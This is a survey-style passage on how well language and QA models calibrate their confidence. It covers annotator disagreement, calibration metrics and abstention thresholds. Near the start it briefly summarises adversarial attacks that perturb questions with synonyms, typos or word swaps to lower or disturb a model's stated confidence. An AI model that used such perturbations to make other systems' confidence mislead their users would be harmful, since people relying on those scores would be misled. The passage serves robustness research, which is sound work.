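When a language model writes its answers, an attacker can target the confidence it states. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered questions to lower this stated confidence while trying to preserve the questions' meaning. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on questions about medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They asked for confidence in four ways, from a bare percentage to an average over several answers with step-by-step reasoning.

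One attack replaced influential words with synonyms. It reduced stated confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points across both models, all questions and all four prompts. It lowered confidence on 29% of the questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions. A cruder attack that randomly replaced, swapped or removed words reduced average confidence by 7.6 points.

Answers changed far more often than these averages suggest. When Obadinma and Zhu added typos to questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B's average confidence with step-by-step reasoning fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but the model now got every question it had originally answered correctly wrong. It was therefore making many confident errors, unless it was much more confident on the other questions.

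The averages combine right and wrong answers on attacked questions, so they do not give confidence on errors. The researchers also did not train the models on attacked questions, which makes the experiment a counterpart to the "none" setting. It shows how much altered text disturbs confidence without such training, but not whether perturbed training would raise confidence. The researchers also tried common defences and found them largely ineffective or counterproductive.

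The prompt strongly affected how often the synonym attack succeeded. When the models gave only an answer and a percentage, the attack lowered their confidence on 3.5% to 25% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. When they also gave a confidence for each step of their reasoning, the range was 43% to 65%. A model that repeatedly states the same high percentage, like an extremely overconfident classifier, produces few changes in confidence to guide the attack. Stable confidence under such an attack may therefore mean only that the stated number rarely changes, even when the answer does.

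## Confidence where human annotators disagree

Wu and colleagues plotted the errors of their BERT models and found high confidence even on questions where the annotators had given different answers. They treated low agreement as a sign that a question is complex and may be hard to answer. If so, a model should also be unsure of its answer. But SQuAD annotators can also differ because they start or end the same answer at different words, which gives a model little reason to be less confident.

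### What disagreement means in SQuAD

To collect additional answers for SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers a passage with its questions and asked them to mark the shortest span that answered each question. The researchers estimated human performance by scoring the second answer to each question against the others. On the test set, 77.0% of these second answers exactly matched one of the others, and the F1 score was 86.8.

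Most mismatches were over non-essential words. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". Agreement was higher for answers with clear boundaries. On the development set, the human F1 score was 95.4 for people's names and 82.4 for verb phrases.

Annotators can also choose different wordings of the same answer. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a passage that gives a rise in sea level as both "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm", which mean the same thing but share no words.

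Disagreement about substance seems to be rarer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 development questions by hand, and for 6.1% they either disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or found no unique answer. One example is a question about "the main goal of criminal punishment", where the passage mentions only "a major goal".

Wu and colleagues label the human side of their plots "human confidence" but do not explain how they computed it, and different formulas can give different values. Suppose two annotators mark "monsoon trough" and a third marks "movement of the monsoon trough". Agreement is 0.67 if measured as the share of annotators who chose the most common answer, 0.33 as the share of annotator pairs that match exactly, and 0.78 as the average F1 score over all pairs.

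They also write that each question has between one and six answers, although the original dataset has at least three for every development and test question. They may have counted only distinct answers, in which case a count of one means that all annotators agreed. If they counted annotators, a count of one means that only one person answered the question, so no disagreement was possible.

The confidence score can also make a model look more confident than the annotators whose answers it reproduces. A model that matched the three annotators exactly would put two thirds of its start probability on "monsoon", one third on "movement" and all of its end probability on "trough". In a 120-word passage, its exact entropy score would be 0.93, and the flat approximation that the researchers used for BERT would give 0.77. Both scores are higher than two of the three measures of the annotators' agreement.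 The score is high partly because it averages the uncertain start with an end on which all three annotators agree.

### Reasonable answers that count as errors

A model can also lose a point for an answer that most people would accept. One SQuAD question is "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" The annotated answer is "secondary school teachers", so "secondary school" fails an exact match, even though the question already mentions teachers.

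Bulian and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took model answers that matched none of the annotated answers and showed raters each one with the question, the passage and an annotated answer. The raters judged whether the model's answer conveyed at least the same information as the annotated answer without adding anything misleading. They accepted 55% of the pairs. The table gives percentages for three models on the SQuAD development set. The last column is calculated from the other two.

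| Model | Exact match | Accuracy as judged by people | Share of exact-match errors that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 83.3 | 41 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 96.7 | 71 |
| LUKE | 89.8 | 96.8 | 68 |

For the two stronger models, about 70% of the "errors" were acceptable answers.

Wu and colleagues do not say whether they used exact match to count errors. BERT's error rate on clean text was about 16%, between the exact-match error rates of BiDAF and XLNet. If they did use exact match, the same problem probably affects their plots. If people would accept between 41% and 71% of the full model's 1,856 errors, roughly 760 to 1,310 of those answers were reasonable, and high confidence in them would not be a fault.

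This could also have contributed to the rise in confidence after perturbed training. A model that has never seen look-alike characters makes many plainly wrong choices. Perturbed training removes many of these errors but has no obvious effect on whether the model includes the word "teachers". Suppose the none and full models each gave 1,000 acceptable answers that counted as errors. These answers would make up 25% of the none model's errors and 54% of the full model's. If models are more confident in such answers than in plainly wrong ones, the average confidence on errors would rise.

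However, this explanation cannot account for the difference between the half and full models, whose error counts were almost the same. It also holds only if errors on altered text resemble those on clean text, which nobody has checked. The 2021 study also found that models' longer answers were more likely to be wrong, which is at least consistent with many errors being about boundaries. Longer answers give a model more opportunities to include or omit a word, though they may also belong to harder questions.

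The number of annotated answers also affects the error count. LUKE's F1 score was 87.3 when measured against one annotated answer per question and 95.0 when measured against all of them. When annotators marked several different spans, more answers count as correct. An error on such a question matches none of those spans, so it is somewhat more likely to be a real mistake, but the question may well have another reasonable answer that no annotator marked.

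Raters could settle much of this by judging the full model's errors in the same way, which would show how many of the errors made with confidence above 0.8 were wrong in substance. Their judgements would be fairly reliable, since two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time in Bulian and colleagues' data.

### Inference with 100 labels per item

A few answers per question also can't measure disagreement well. If a population is split 60 to 40 between two answers, three randomly chosen people will all give the same answer 28% of the time. Researchers have mostly used a different task, with many more annotations, to study how confidence varies with disagreement.

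In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In 2020, Nie, Zhou and Bansal published ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each item. They selected items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had chosen the same label.

Some of these items turned out to be clear. All 100 annotators chose neutral when the first sentence described a young girl playing with a Slinky and the second claimed that she was five years old. The votes on other items were almost evenly split. When the first sentence was "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the second was "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

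Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, used ChaosNLI to test whether adversarially collected training data makes models overconfident on ambiguous items. They trained one RoBERTa-large model on about 943,000 ordinary examples from the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, a second on about 163,000 examples that people had written to fool a model, and a third on all of these examples combined. They tested the models on 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI.

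The three models were about equally accurate, whether the researchers scored them against the most common label or a randomly chosen annotator's, but they differed in confidence. The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy, which is 1 when a model is certain and 3 when it gives all three labels the same probability. The model trained only on adversarial data had extremely low perplexity on many more items than the others. Its perplexity also rose less as the annotators' perplexity increased.

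Its probabilities were also further from the annotators' votes, and the gap grew faster on more ambiguous items. On SNLI, it was significantly worse calibrated than the others when its confidence was above 80%. On MultiNLI, the difference was borderline and appeared only at the highest confidence levels. The model trained on all the data behaved much like the one trained on ordinary data.

Li and Michael suggest that this resulted from how people collected the adversarial examples. An example stayed in the dataset only if several people agreed on its label, which may have removed many ambiguous ones. The remaining training data would then contain few examples that people disagree about. The people who wrote the examples may also have preferred clear-cut ones, because they wanted to be sure the model was wrong. In an earlier study, an expert judged that only about 5% of the examples could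 reasonably have more than one label, although a single expert may miss disagreements that a crowd would show.

The researchers concede that the two kinds of data differ in other ways. The adversarial examples may be unlike the test items, in which case adding ordinary data would help by making the test more familiar to the model. The researchers would then have expected lower accuracy as well, which is a reasonable objection to this explanation but not a decisive one, because confidence can change a lot without affecting accuracy. Dataset size is another possible explanation, since the ordinary data was almost six times larger and would dominate the combined set. Training a model on 163,000 randomly chosen ordinary examples would help separate the effect of size from that of the collection method.

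The experiment is related to the 2021 result but does not replicate it. Wu and colleagues altered existing passages and kept the same questions and answers, so there was no filter to remove ambiguous examples. Li and Michael also measured confidence on all items, not just errors. Adding ordinary data removed the excess confidence in the inference experiment, but the "both" model still had confidence above 0.8 in its errors.

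### Why a perfect match looks miscalibrated

Researchers usually count a model's answer as right if it matches the label that most annotators chose. Baan and colleagues argue that this makes calibration meaningless when people really disagree. Their example is a hypothetical classifier, the oracle, which gives each label a probability equal to its share of the annotators' votes. For the loom item, it would give entailment 0.35, neutral 0.31 and contradiction 0.34.

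The oracle always chooses the most common label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is below 100% wherever annotators disagree, so it appears underconfident. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's expected calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary RoBERTa model that got only 74% of the labels right. The oracle's average confidence must therefore have been about 75%. To reach an error of zero, it would need 100% confidence on every item, and its confidence would then no longer reflect the disagreement.

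The size of the effect depends on the data. ChaosNLI contains items chosen for low agreement, and the oracle would have a much smaller error on a dataset with little disagreement.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the annotators on each item. Let $f_c(x)$ be the model's probability for label $c$ on item $x$, let $\pi_c(x)$ be the share of annotators who chose that label, and let $H$ be the entropy. Two of their measures are

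$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\pi(x)), \qquad \mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)|$$

The entropy error, EntCE, is negative when the model is more certain than the annotators and positive when it is less certain. The distribution error, DistCE, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

Suppose the annotators split 50%, 30% and 20% over three labels, and a model gives those labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The annotators' entropy is 1.03 and the model's is 0.39, so the entropy error is −0.64. The distribution error is half the sum of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, which is 0.40.

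The entropy error alone can be misleading. A model with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 has the same entropy as the annotators, so its entropy error is zero even though it gives the highest probability to the label they chose least. Its distribution error, however, is 0.30. The researchers also count how often a model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators, and RoBERTa did so on 62% of the items.

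They then applied temperature scaling, dividing all of the model's scores by 2. To see the best the method could do, they chose the constant that gave the lowest expected calibration error on the test set itself. Scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but lowered the average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Extending the three-label example shows how the two results can differ. The same model also gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on an item where all the annotators chose the first label. Dividing its scores by 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 on both items.

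| Item | Annotators' votes | Distribution error before scaling | Distribution error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Unanimous | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Scaling makes the model less certain about every item, so it helps on the contested item and does equal harm on the unanimous one. After scaling, RoBERTa similarly had fewer very large distribution errors but also fewer items on which it matched the annotators almost perfectly. Its average entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, which means it went from being more certain than the annotators to less certain.

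For comparison, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated them as the predictions of a human classifier. Two such classifiers had almost identical patterns of error, which were very different from RoBERTa's, with or without scaling. The researchers judged the human classifiers against all 100 votes, including the 20 drawn. This overlap makes the human classifiers look somewhat better than they should, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

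### Calibration against individual annotators

Researchers can also keep the expected calibration error and change what counts as a correct answer. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) score each answer against the label of a randomly drawn annotator and average over 100 draws. A confidence of 0.7 is then correct if 70% of annotators would choose the same label. The oracle would be calibrated under this rule.

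The researchers first give an artificial example with three groups of points, one of which is ambiguous. In the ambiguous group, 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels made the model more confident, since that label was never wrong. Calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual annotators' labels.

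On ChaosNLI, the models were far too confident before scaling, so either form of scaling helped. The table gives the calibration error against individual annotators, in per cent.

| Model | No scaling | Scaling fitted to majority labels | Scaling fitted to all annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 |

Fitting to all the annotators' labels removed about 70% of the error that remained after ordinary scaling, but the fit to individual items improved much less. For RoBERTa-large, the Brier score, here the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes, fell only from 0.537 to 0.520. This supports Baan and colleagues' point that a good average can hide poor matches on individual items. A single constant for the whole dataset cannot make a model less certain on contested items and more certain on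 clear ones.

Predicting the majority label is also a different task from predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, yet captures none of the disagreement. The study also found that models trained to reason by rewards for verifiably correct answers were worse at predicting disagreement, and it advises caution in using them when annotators often disagree.

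### Disagreement as ambiguity or as noise

These alternative measures are appropriate only if annotators' votes are worth reproducing, which they are not when a task has one right answer and some annotators got it wrong. Li and Michael acknowledge that some projects aim to minimise disagreement and learn a single correct label for each input. In such projects, disputed examples show where the instructions need improvement, and a model that reproduced the disagreement would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

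Even ChaosNLI, which had strict quality control, has items that support this view. A loom is for weaving, so a careful reader could argue that the woman is definitely not sewing and that the 35 votes for entailment are errors. Another could reply that annotators were using "sewing" loosely, as many people do. The votes alone do not show who is right. Baan and colleagues accept that separating real disagreement from noise is an important challenge, and that one group's votes may not represent another's.

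The argument that disagreement is noise is stronger for SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended that annotators answer five questions in two minutes, which leaves 24 seconds for each. At least one additional annotator marked the question as unanswerable in 2.6% of cases, and some of these annotators may have overlooked the answer. Many questions also ask for a name, date or number for which the passage gives only one answer.

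The rest of the disagreement is not noise either. An annotator who marks "movement of the monsoon trough" has not made a mistake, and the passage for the question about criminal punishment does leave the main goal open. The Bulian raters agreed far more often about whether an answer was good enough than SQuAD annotators did about an answer's exact boundaries. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement in SQuAD is about how to mark an answer rather than what the answer is.

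The meaning of a confident error depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the passage is clear but the annotators were careless, a good model should be confident in the right answer, so the fault in a confident error is the answer rather than the confidence. If the annotators disagreed about where the answer starts and ends, the model's answer may be acceptable. The disagreement gives the model a reason to be unsure only when the passage supports several different answers. Wu and colleagues' plots combine all three cases.

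### How weakly confidence follows disagreement

Models that have not been trained on perturbed text are often highly confident where people disagree. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) covers 29 pretrained models, of which 24 are small BERT models and five are language models with about a billion parameters each. The researchers trained the models on inference data, then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the ChaosNLI items ranked by the models' average entropy and by the annotators' entropy.

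On SNLI items, the correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement was 0.39 for the BERT models and 0.28 for the larger ones. On MultiNLI, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.13. Models were therefore only slightly less certain on contested SNLI items, and their uncertainty on MultiNLI was almost unrelated to whether people disagreed.

The models made more mistakes where annotators disagreed. The researchers compared items that most of the models got wrong with items that most got right. When they paired random items from the two groups, annotators disagreed more about the item that the models got wrong in 58% to 72% of pairs, depending on the models and the dataset. If SQuAD follows the same pattern, a plot of only errors will contain an unusually large share of contested questions.

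Training on a single label per example is one likely cause of models' high confidence where annotators disagree. Any probability that a model gives to another label increases its loss, even if 40% of annotators chose that label. SQuAD's training questions have one annotated answer each, although a model could still learn from many similar questions that annotators begin and end answers in different places.

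To test this explanation, Mickus and colleagues trained models to reproduce annotators' votes on DynaSent, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. The correlation between model and human entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.14 for the BERT models and from 0.12 to 0.20 for the larger models. Training on a single label is therefore at most part of the problem. But DynaSent's five votes per sentence give only a rough measure of disagreement, and the researchers did not tune each model separately. They note that more accurate models might follow human disagreement more closely.

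A newer test suggests that the problem also affects models' self-reported confidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares six models on 498 texts that five people had each scored for politeness from 1 to 25. The correlation between a model's self-reported confidence and the spread of the human scores was never stronger than 0.14. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, so in those cases models were slightly more confident when people disagreed more.

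These experiments use classification, not questions about a passage, and none compares different amounts of training on perturbed text, but they make Wu and colleagues' observation about the clean-trained model less surprising. They also mean that a filter based on a model's confidence will often accept answers on which people would disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, raises the possibility of using annotator disagreement instead to choose which comments a human moderator should see, but notes that it is unclear whether this would work better. A new comment or question has no annotations, so a system would first have to predict the disagreement.

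## When confident errors are a calibration failure

A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9, so a plot of errors alone cannot show whether a model is overconfident. A calibrated model's confidence in its errors depends on how often it gives each level of confidence.

### Confident errors in a calibrated model

Let $C$ be a calibrated model's confidence in an answer. The answer is wrong with probability $1-C$, so each level of confidence contributes to the errors in proportion to $1-C$. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all answers, the average confidence on errors is

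$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-C]}$$

Two invented models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A answers 500 with confidence 0.9 and gets 450 right. It answers the other 500 with confidence 0.35 and gets 175 right, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. It makes 50 errors at 0.9 and 325 at 0.35, so its average confidence on errors is 0.42.

Model B gives 900 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 810 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.35, of which 35 are right, so its accuracy is 84.5%. It makes 90 errors at 0.9 and 65 at 0.35, so its average confidence in its errors is 0.67. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but B is much more confident in its errors than the other model.

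Now suppose that model B gives 450 of its right answers a confidence of 1 instead of 0.9, and nothing else changes. Of the 450 answers left at 0.9, only 360 (80%) are right. The model's accuracy is still 84.5%, but its average confidence has risen to 0.89 and its expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.045. The confidence of each error is unchanged, and their average is still 0.67, so only measurements that include the right answers reveal the overconfidence.

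With $a$ for accuracy, the formula for a calibrated model can also take this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid \text{wrong}] = a - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{1-a}$$

A calibrated model's average confidence on errors cannot exceed its accuracy. If two calibrated models are equally accurate, the one whose confidence varies less from answer to answer is, on average, more confident in its errors.

### What the 2021 plots can establish

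Wu and colleagues' "none" model got roughly 62% of the SQuAD questions right, and their "full" model got 82%. These accuracies are close to those of models A and B, so confidence on errors could have risen a lot between the "none" and "full" models without any calibration failure.

The "half" and "full" models, however, were about equally accurate. If both were calibrated and the "full" model was more confident in its errors on average, its confidence must have varied less. Its confidence would then have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is a different fault from overconfidence.

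The error counts provide some evidence that isn't in the plots. The "both" model got about 79% of the questions right, yet all its errors had scores above 0.8. If the score were a probability of being right, this model would be overconfident, because a calibrated model's average confidence on errors cannot exceed its accuracy. The "full" model could be calibrated only if its scores on errors averaged no more than 0.82.

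The entropy score is not the probability that an answer is right. In a 120-word passage, a model can score 0.8 when the product of its start and end probabilities is only 0.72, which is lower than either model's accuracy. Some of the answers counted as errors may also have been acceptable, in which case the counts understate the models' accuracy. Overconfidence is plausible for both models, but Wu and colleagues did not publish the figures needed to establish it.

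Measuring the fraction of wrong answers whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 80%, would make the plots look more conclusive than they are. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists this fraction among less common calibration measures. With the entropy score as confidence, it would be 100% for the "full" and "both" models. But it would also be 58% for model B and 13% for model A, which are both perfectly calibrated.

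### Evidence that would show a calibration failure

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each answer. They found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they describe the review as an illustration and may have missed some results.

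To check the calibration of the 2021 models, a researcher would replace the entropy score with an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, such as the probability of the best span. The researcher would then draw a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against average confidence for the same groups that the ECE uses. Groups whose accuracy is below their average confidence are evidence of overconfidence.

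Small gaps between confidence and accuracy can arise by chance. If a calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, it will get at least two of them wrong 26% of the time. Among the 450 answers that the altered model B gives at 0.9, we would expect 45 errors, with a standard deviation of about six. It makes 90, far too many to be due to chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes resampling methods that estimate this uncertainty for a whole test set. It also notes that with enough data, a test will reject perfect calibration for any real model, so the size of the gap matters as well as its statistical significance.

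To blame perturbed training, the researcher would also have to show that it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. The "none" model was much less accurate than the "full" model, so it may have been more overconfident even though some of its errors had low confidence. In that case, perturbed training would have improved calibration while raising confidence on errors.

A model can also be calibrated overall because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Lane describes a diagram for finding such groups of questions within each level of confidence. The researcher would test the claim about questions on which annotators disagreed by comparing confidence with accuracy on those questions separately. Even then, a single correct answer may be the wrong standard, as Baan and colleagues argue.

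### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model can be well calibrated and still be bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold is lowered. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) specifies. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

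| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Average confidence on errors | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The altered model B is the only miscalibrated model, but it has the best ranking. An operator who accepted only its answers with confidence 1 would get 450 answers and no errors, which is not possible with either calibrated model. By contrast, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.845 and was right 84.5% of the time would be calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

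Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because AUROC doesn't change when a model inflates all its scores equally. This limitation is serious if people read the scores as probabilities. It matters less for a filter whose operator sets the threshold using questions with known answers, because then only the order of the scores affects which answers users see.

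AUROC would also suit the 2021 data. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that a ranking measure does not depend on the scale of the scores, so a researcher with the original entropy scores could compute an AUROC for each of the four models without converting the scores first. If the AUROC was lower for the "full" model than for the "half" model, confidence would have become less useful for finding errors.

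A risk-coverage curve describes a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. As the threshold changes, the curve plots risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions it answers. Suppose a system has ten answers with confidence 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and the ones at 0.92, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 are wrong.

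| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.45 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but here the strictest threshold in the table has twice the risk of the one at 0.65 because of the error at 0.92. If that error had a confidence of 0.35 instead, the system could show five answers without a mistake, and its AUROC would rise from 0.79 to 0.96.

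The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In Kamath and colleagues' mixed test, it was 20.5% when they used the probability of the top answer and 18.5% when they used their trained calibrator. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 9.6% rather than zero, because the wrong answers are still included at high coverage. At a required accuracy of 90%, the model could answer 21% of the questions using its top probability, 29% using the calibrator and 67% with a perfect ranking.

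Better calibration does not necessarily make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that recalibration cut a system's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but reduced the area under its risk-coverage curve only from 0.079 to 0.076. The recalibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the confidence order of two answers, so it could do little to improve their ranking.

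A calibrated filter can also withhold too many answers to be useful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter with calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.85 released only two of 2,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. Both were right, so the risk was zero.

### How a low calibration error can hide confident errors

Si and colleagues show that ECE can improve even when confidence scores do not help users identify errors. They took a system trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several passages. The system answered 24.5% of these questions correctly and was usually far too confident. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.44 to 0.14, but put every answer's confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed in that narrow range.

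Grouping answers to compute the expected calibration error (ECE) hides the mix of right and wrong answers within each group. If a group contains one right answer and one wrong answer, each with confidence 0.5, its accuracy equals its average confidence and it adds nothing to the ECE. In one example from Natural Questions, the system was asked who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*. The passage names Urge Overkill, who covered the song, and Neil Diamond, who first recorded it. The system wrongly chose Neil Diamond with confidence 0.93. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.58, which a user could still take as mild support for the answer.

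They propose a measure called the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(1 - \bar{C}_{\text{right}}\big) + \bar{C}_{\text{wrong}}\Big]$$

Here $\bar{C}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{C}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidence on right and wrong answers. The 2021 plots cover only the second. Equal weighting matters most when errors are rare. If 95% of a model's answers are right, an ordinary average of the error in each score could look good even if the model was certain of every wrong answer.

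Si and colleagues also showed participants 100 questions with the system's answers and asked whether each answer was right. Five people saw no confidence scores, and three other groups of five each saw a different kind of score. One kind was 1 if enough versions of the model saved during training had given the same answer, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with an F1 score for how well participants identified the right answers.

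| Confidence shown | ECE | MacroCE | Participants' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.46 |
| Unadjusted | 0.304 | 0.445 | 0.48 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.425 | 0.54 |
| Agreement between saved versions | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.58 |

Temperature scaling had the best ECE, but people did best with the scores that had the best MacroCE. This is only modest support for MacroCE, because the difference between 0.54 and 0.58 is small for groups of five. A baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a separate set of questions, provides a stronger argument against relying on ECE alone. It had the lowest ECE of any method tested, 0.02, although its scores contained no information about which answers were right. Its MacroCE was 0.50, as it is for any constant score.

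However, MacroCE does not show whether a model is calibrated. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but their MacroCE is 0.34 and 0.40, and the altered, overconfident version of B has a lower MacroCE than B, at 0.37. Lane explains that measures that score each answer separately reach zero only if the model is always right and fully confident.

MacroCE can also reward false certainty. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and one of its answers has a 60% chance of being right. The expected penalty is lowest if the model gives that answer a confidence of 1. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, avoids this problem because its expected penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.6. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence scores to express uncertainty.

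### When some errors cost more than others

Confident errors can be worth reducing even if a model is calibrated. For example, on 1,000 questions with a confidence threshold of 0.9, model A shows 500 answers with 50 errors and model B shows 900 with 90. The risk is 10% in both cases, but B's users see almost twice as many wrong answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses a version of the risk-coverage curve that measures accepted errors as a share of all questions, which would give 5% for A and 9% for B. Whether B is worse depends on how the harm from its 40 extra errors compares with the value of its 360 extra right answers.

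If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $k$, showing an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ gains $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.99. A question about a singer should therefore have a lower threshold than a question about a drug dose. If the threshold for the drug question is 0.99, neither model A nor model B could answer it, because their confidence never exceeds 0.9. Recalibrating them would not help, since their confidence scores are already accurate.

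A calibrated average can also hide lower accuracy on the questions where errors do the most harm. Suppose 100 of model B's 900 answers at 0.9 confidence are about drug doses, and 70 of those are right. If 740 of the other 800 are right, the 900 answers are still 90% accurate overall. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention drug doses and invented court decisions as cases where a confident error is especially dangerous, because a user has no warning and may not be able to spot the mistake.

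*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) presents a question-answering test that gives more weight to confident errors when people do not know the answer either. Each of its 243 questions is a series of clues that become easier, and expert writers chose clues that misled GPT-3.5. Human teams competed against models to answer first. At each clue, the test's measure, CalScore, multiplies the model's confidence by $1 - h_t$, where $h_t$ is the share of the human teams' answers up to that clue that were right. It adds the result if the model's answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. An error with confidence 0.9 therefore subtracts 0.81 when $h_t$ is 0.1, but only 0.18 when $h_t$ is 0.8.

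The weighting raised the calibration error of all six models tested, for example from 0.790 to 0.881 for Mistral-7B when the model stated its confidence in words. Some of that increase comes from the measure itself, because even a model that was right and fully confident at every clue would have an error above zero once the human teams started to give right answers.

Their comparison of when people and models chose to answer is more informative. When they had a right answer, people were more than 50% likely to offer it on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When they had a wrong answer, models were typically more likely than people to offer it. Raising all of a model's confidence scores would make it offer more right answers but also more wrong ones, and lowering them would make it offer fewer of both. The models' main fault was therefore that their confidence scores separated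 right answers from wrong ones poorly, which no uniform change to the scores can correct.

Most benchmarks do not discourage such errors, because they score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense support a proposal to penalise confident errors more than abstentions. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9 and abstaining scored zero, answering would raise a calibrated model's expected score only when its confidence exceeded 0.9.

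## Ways to lower confidence on remaining errors

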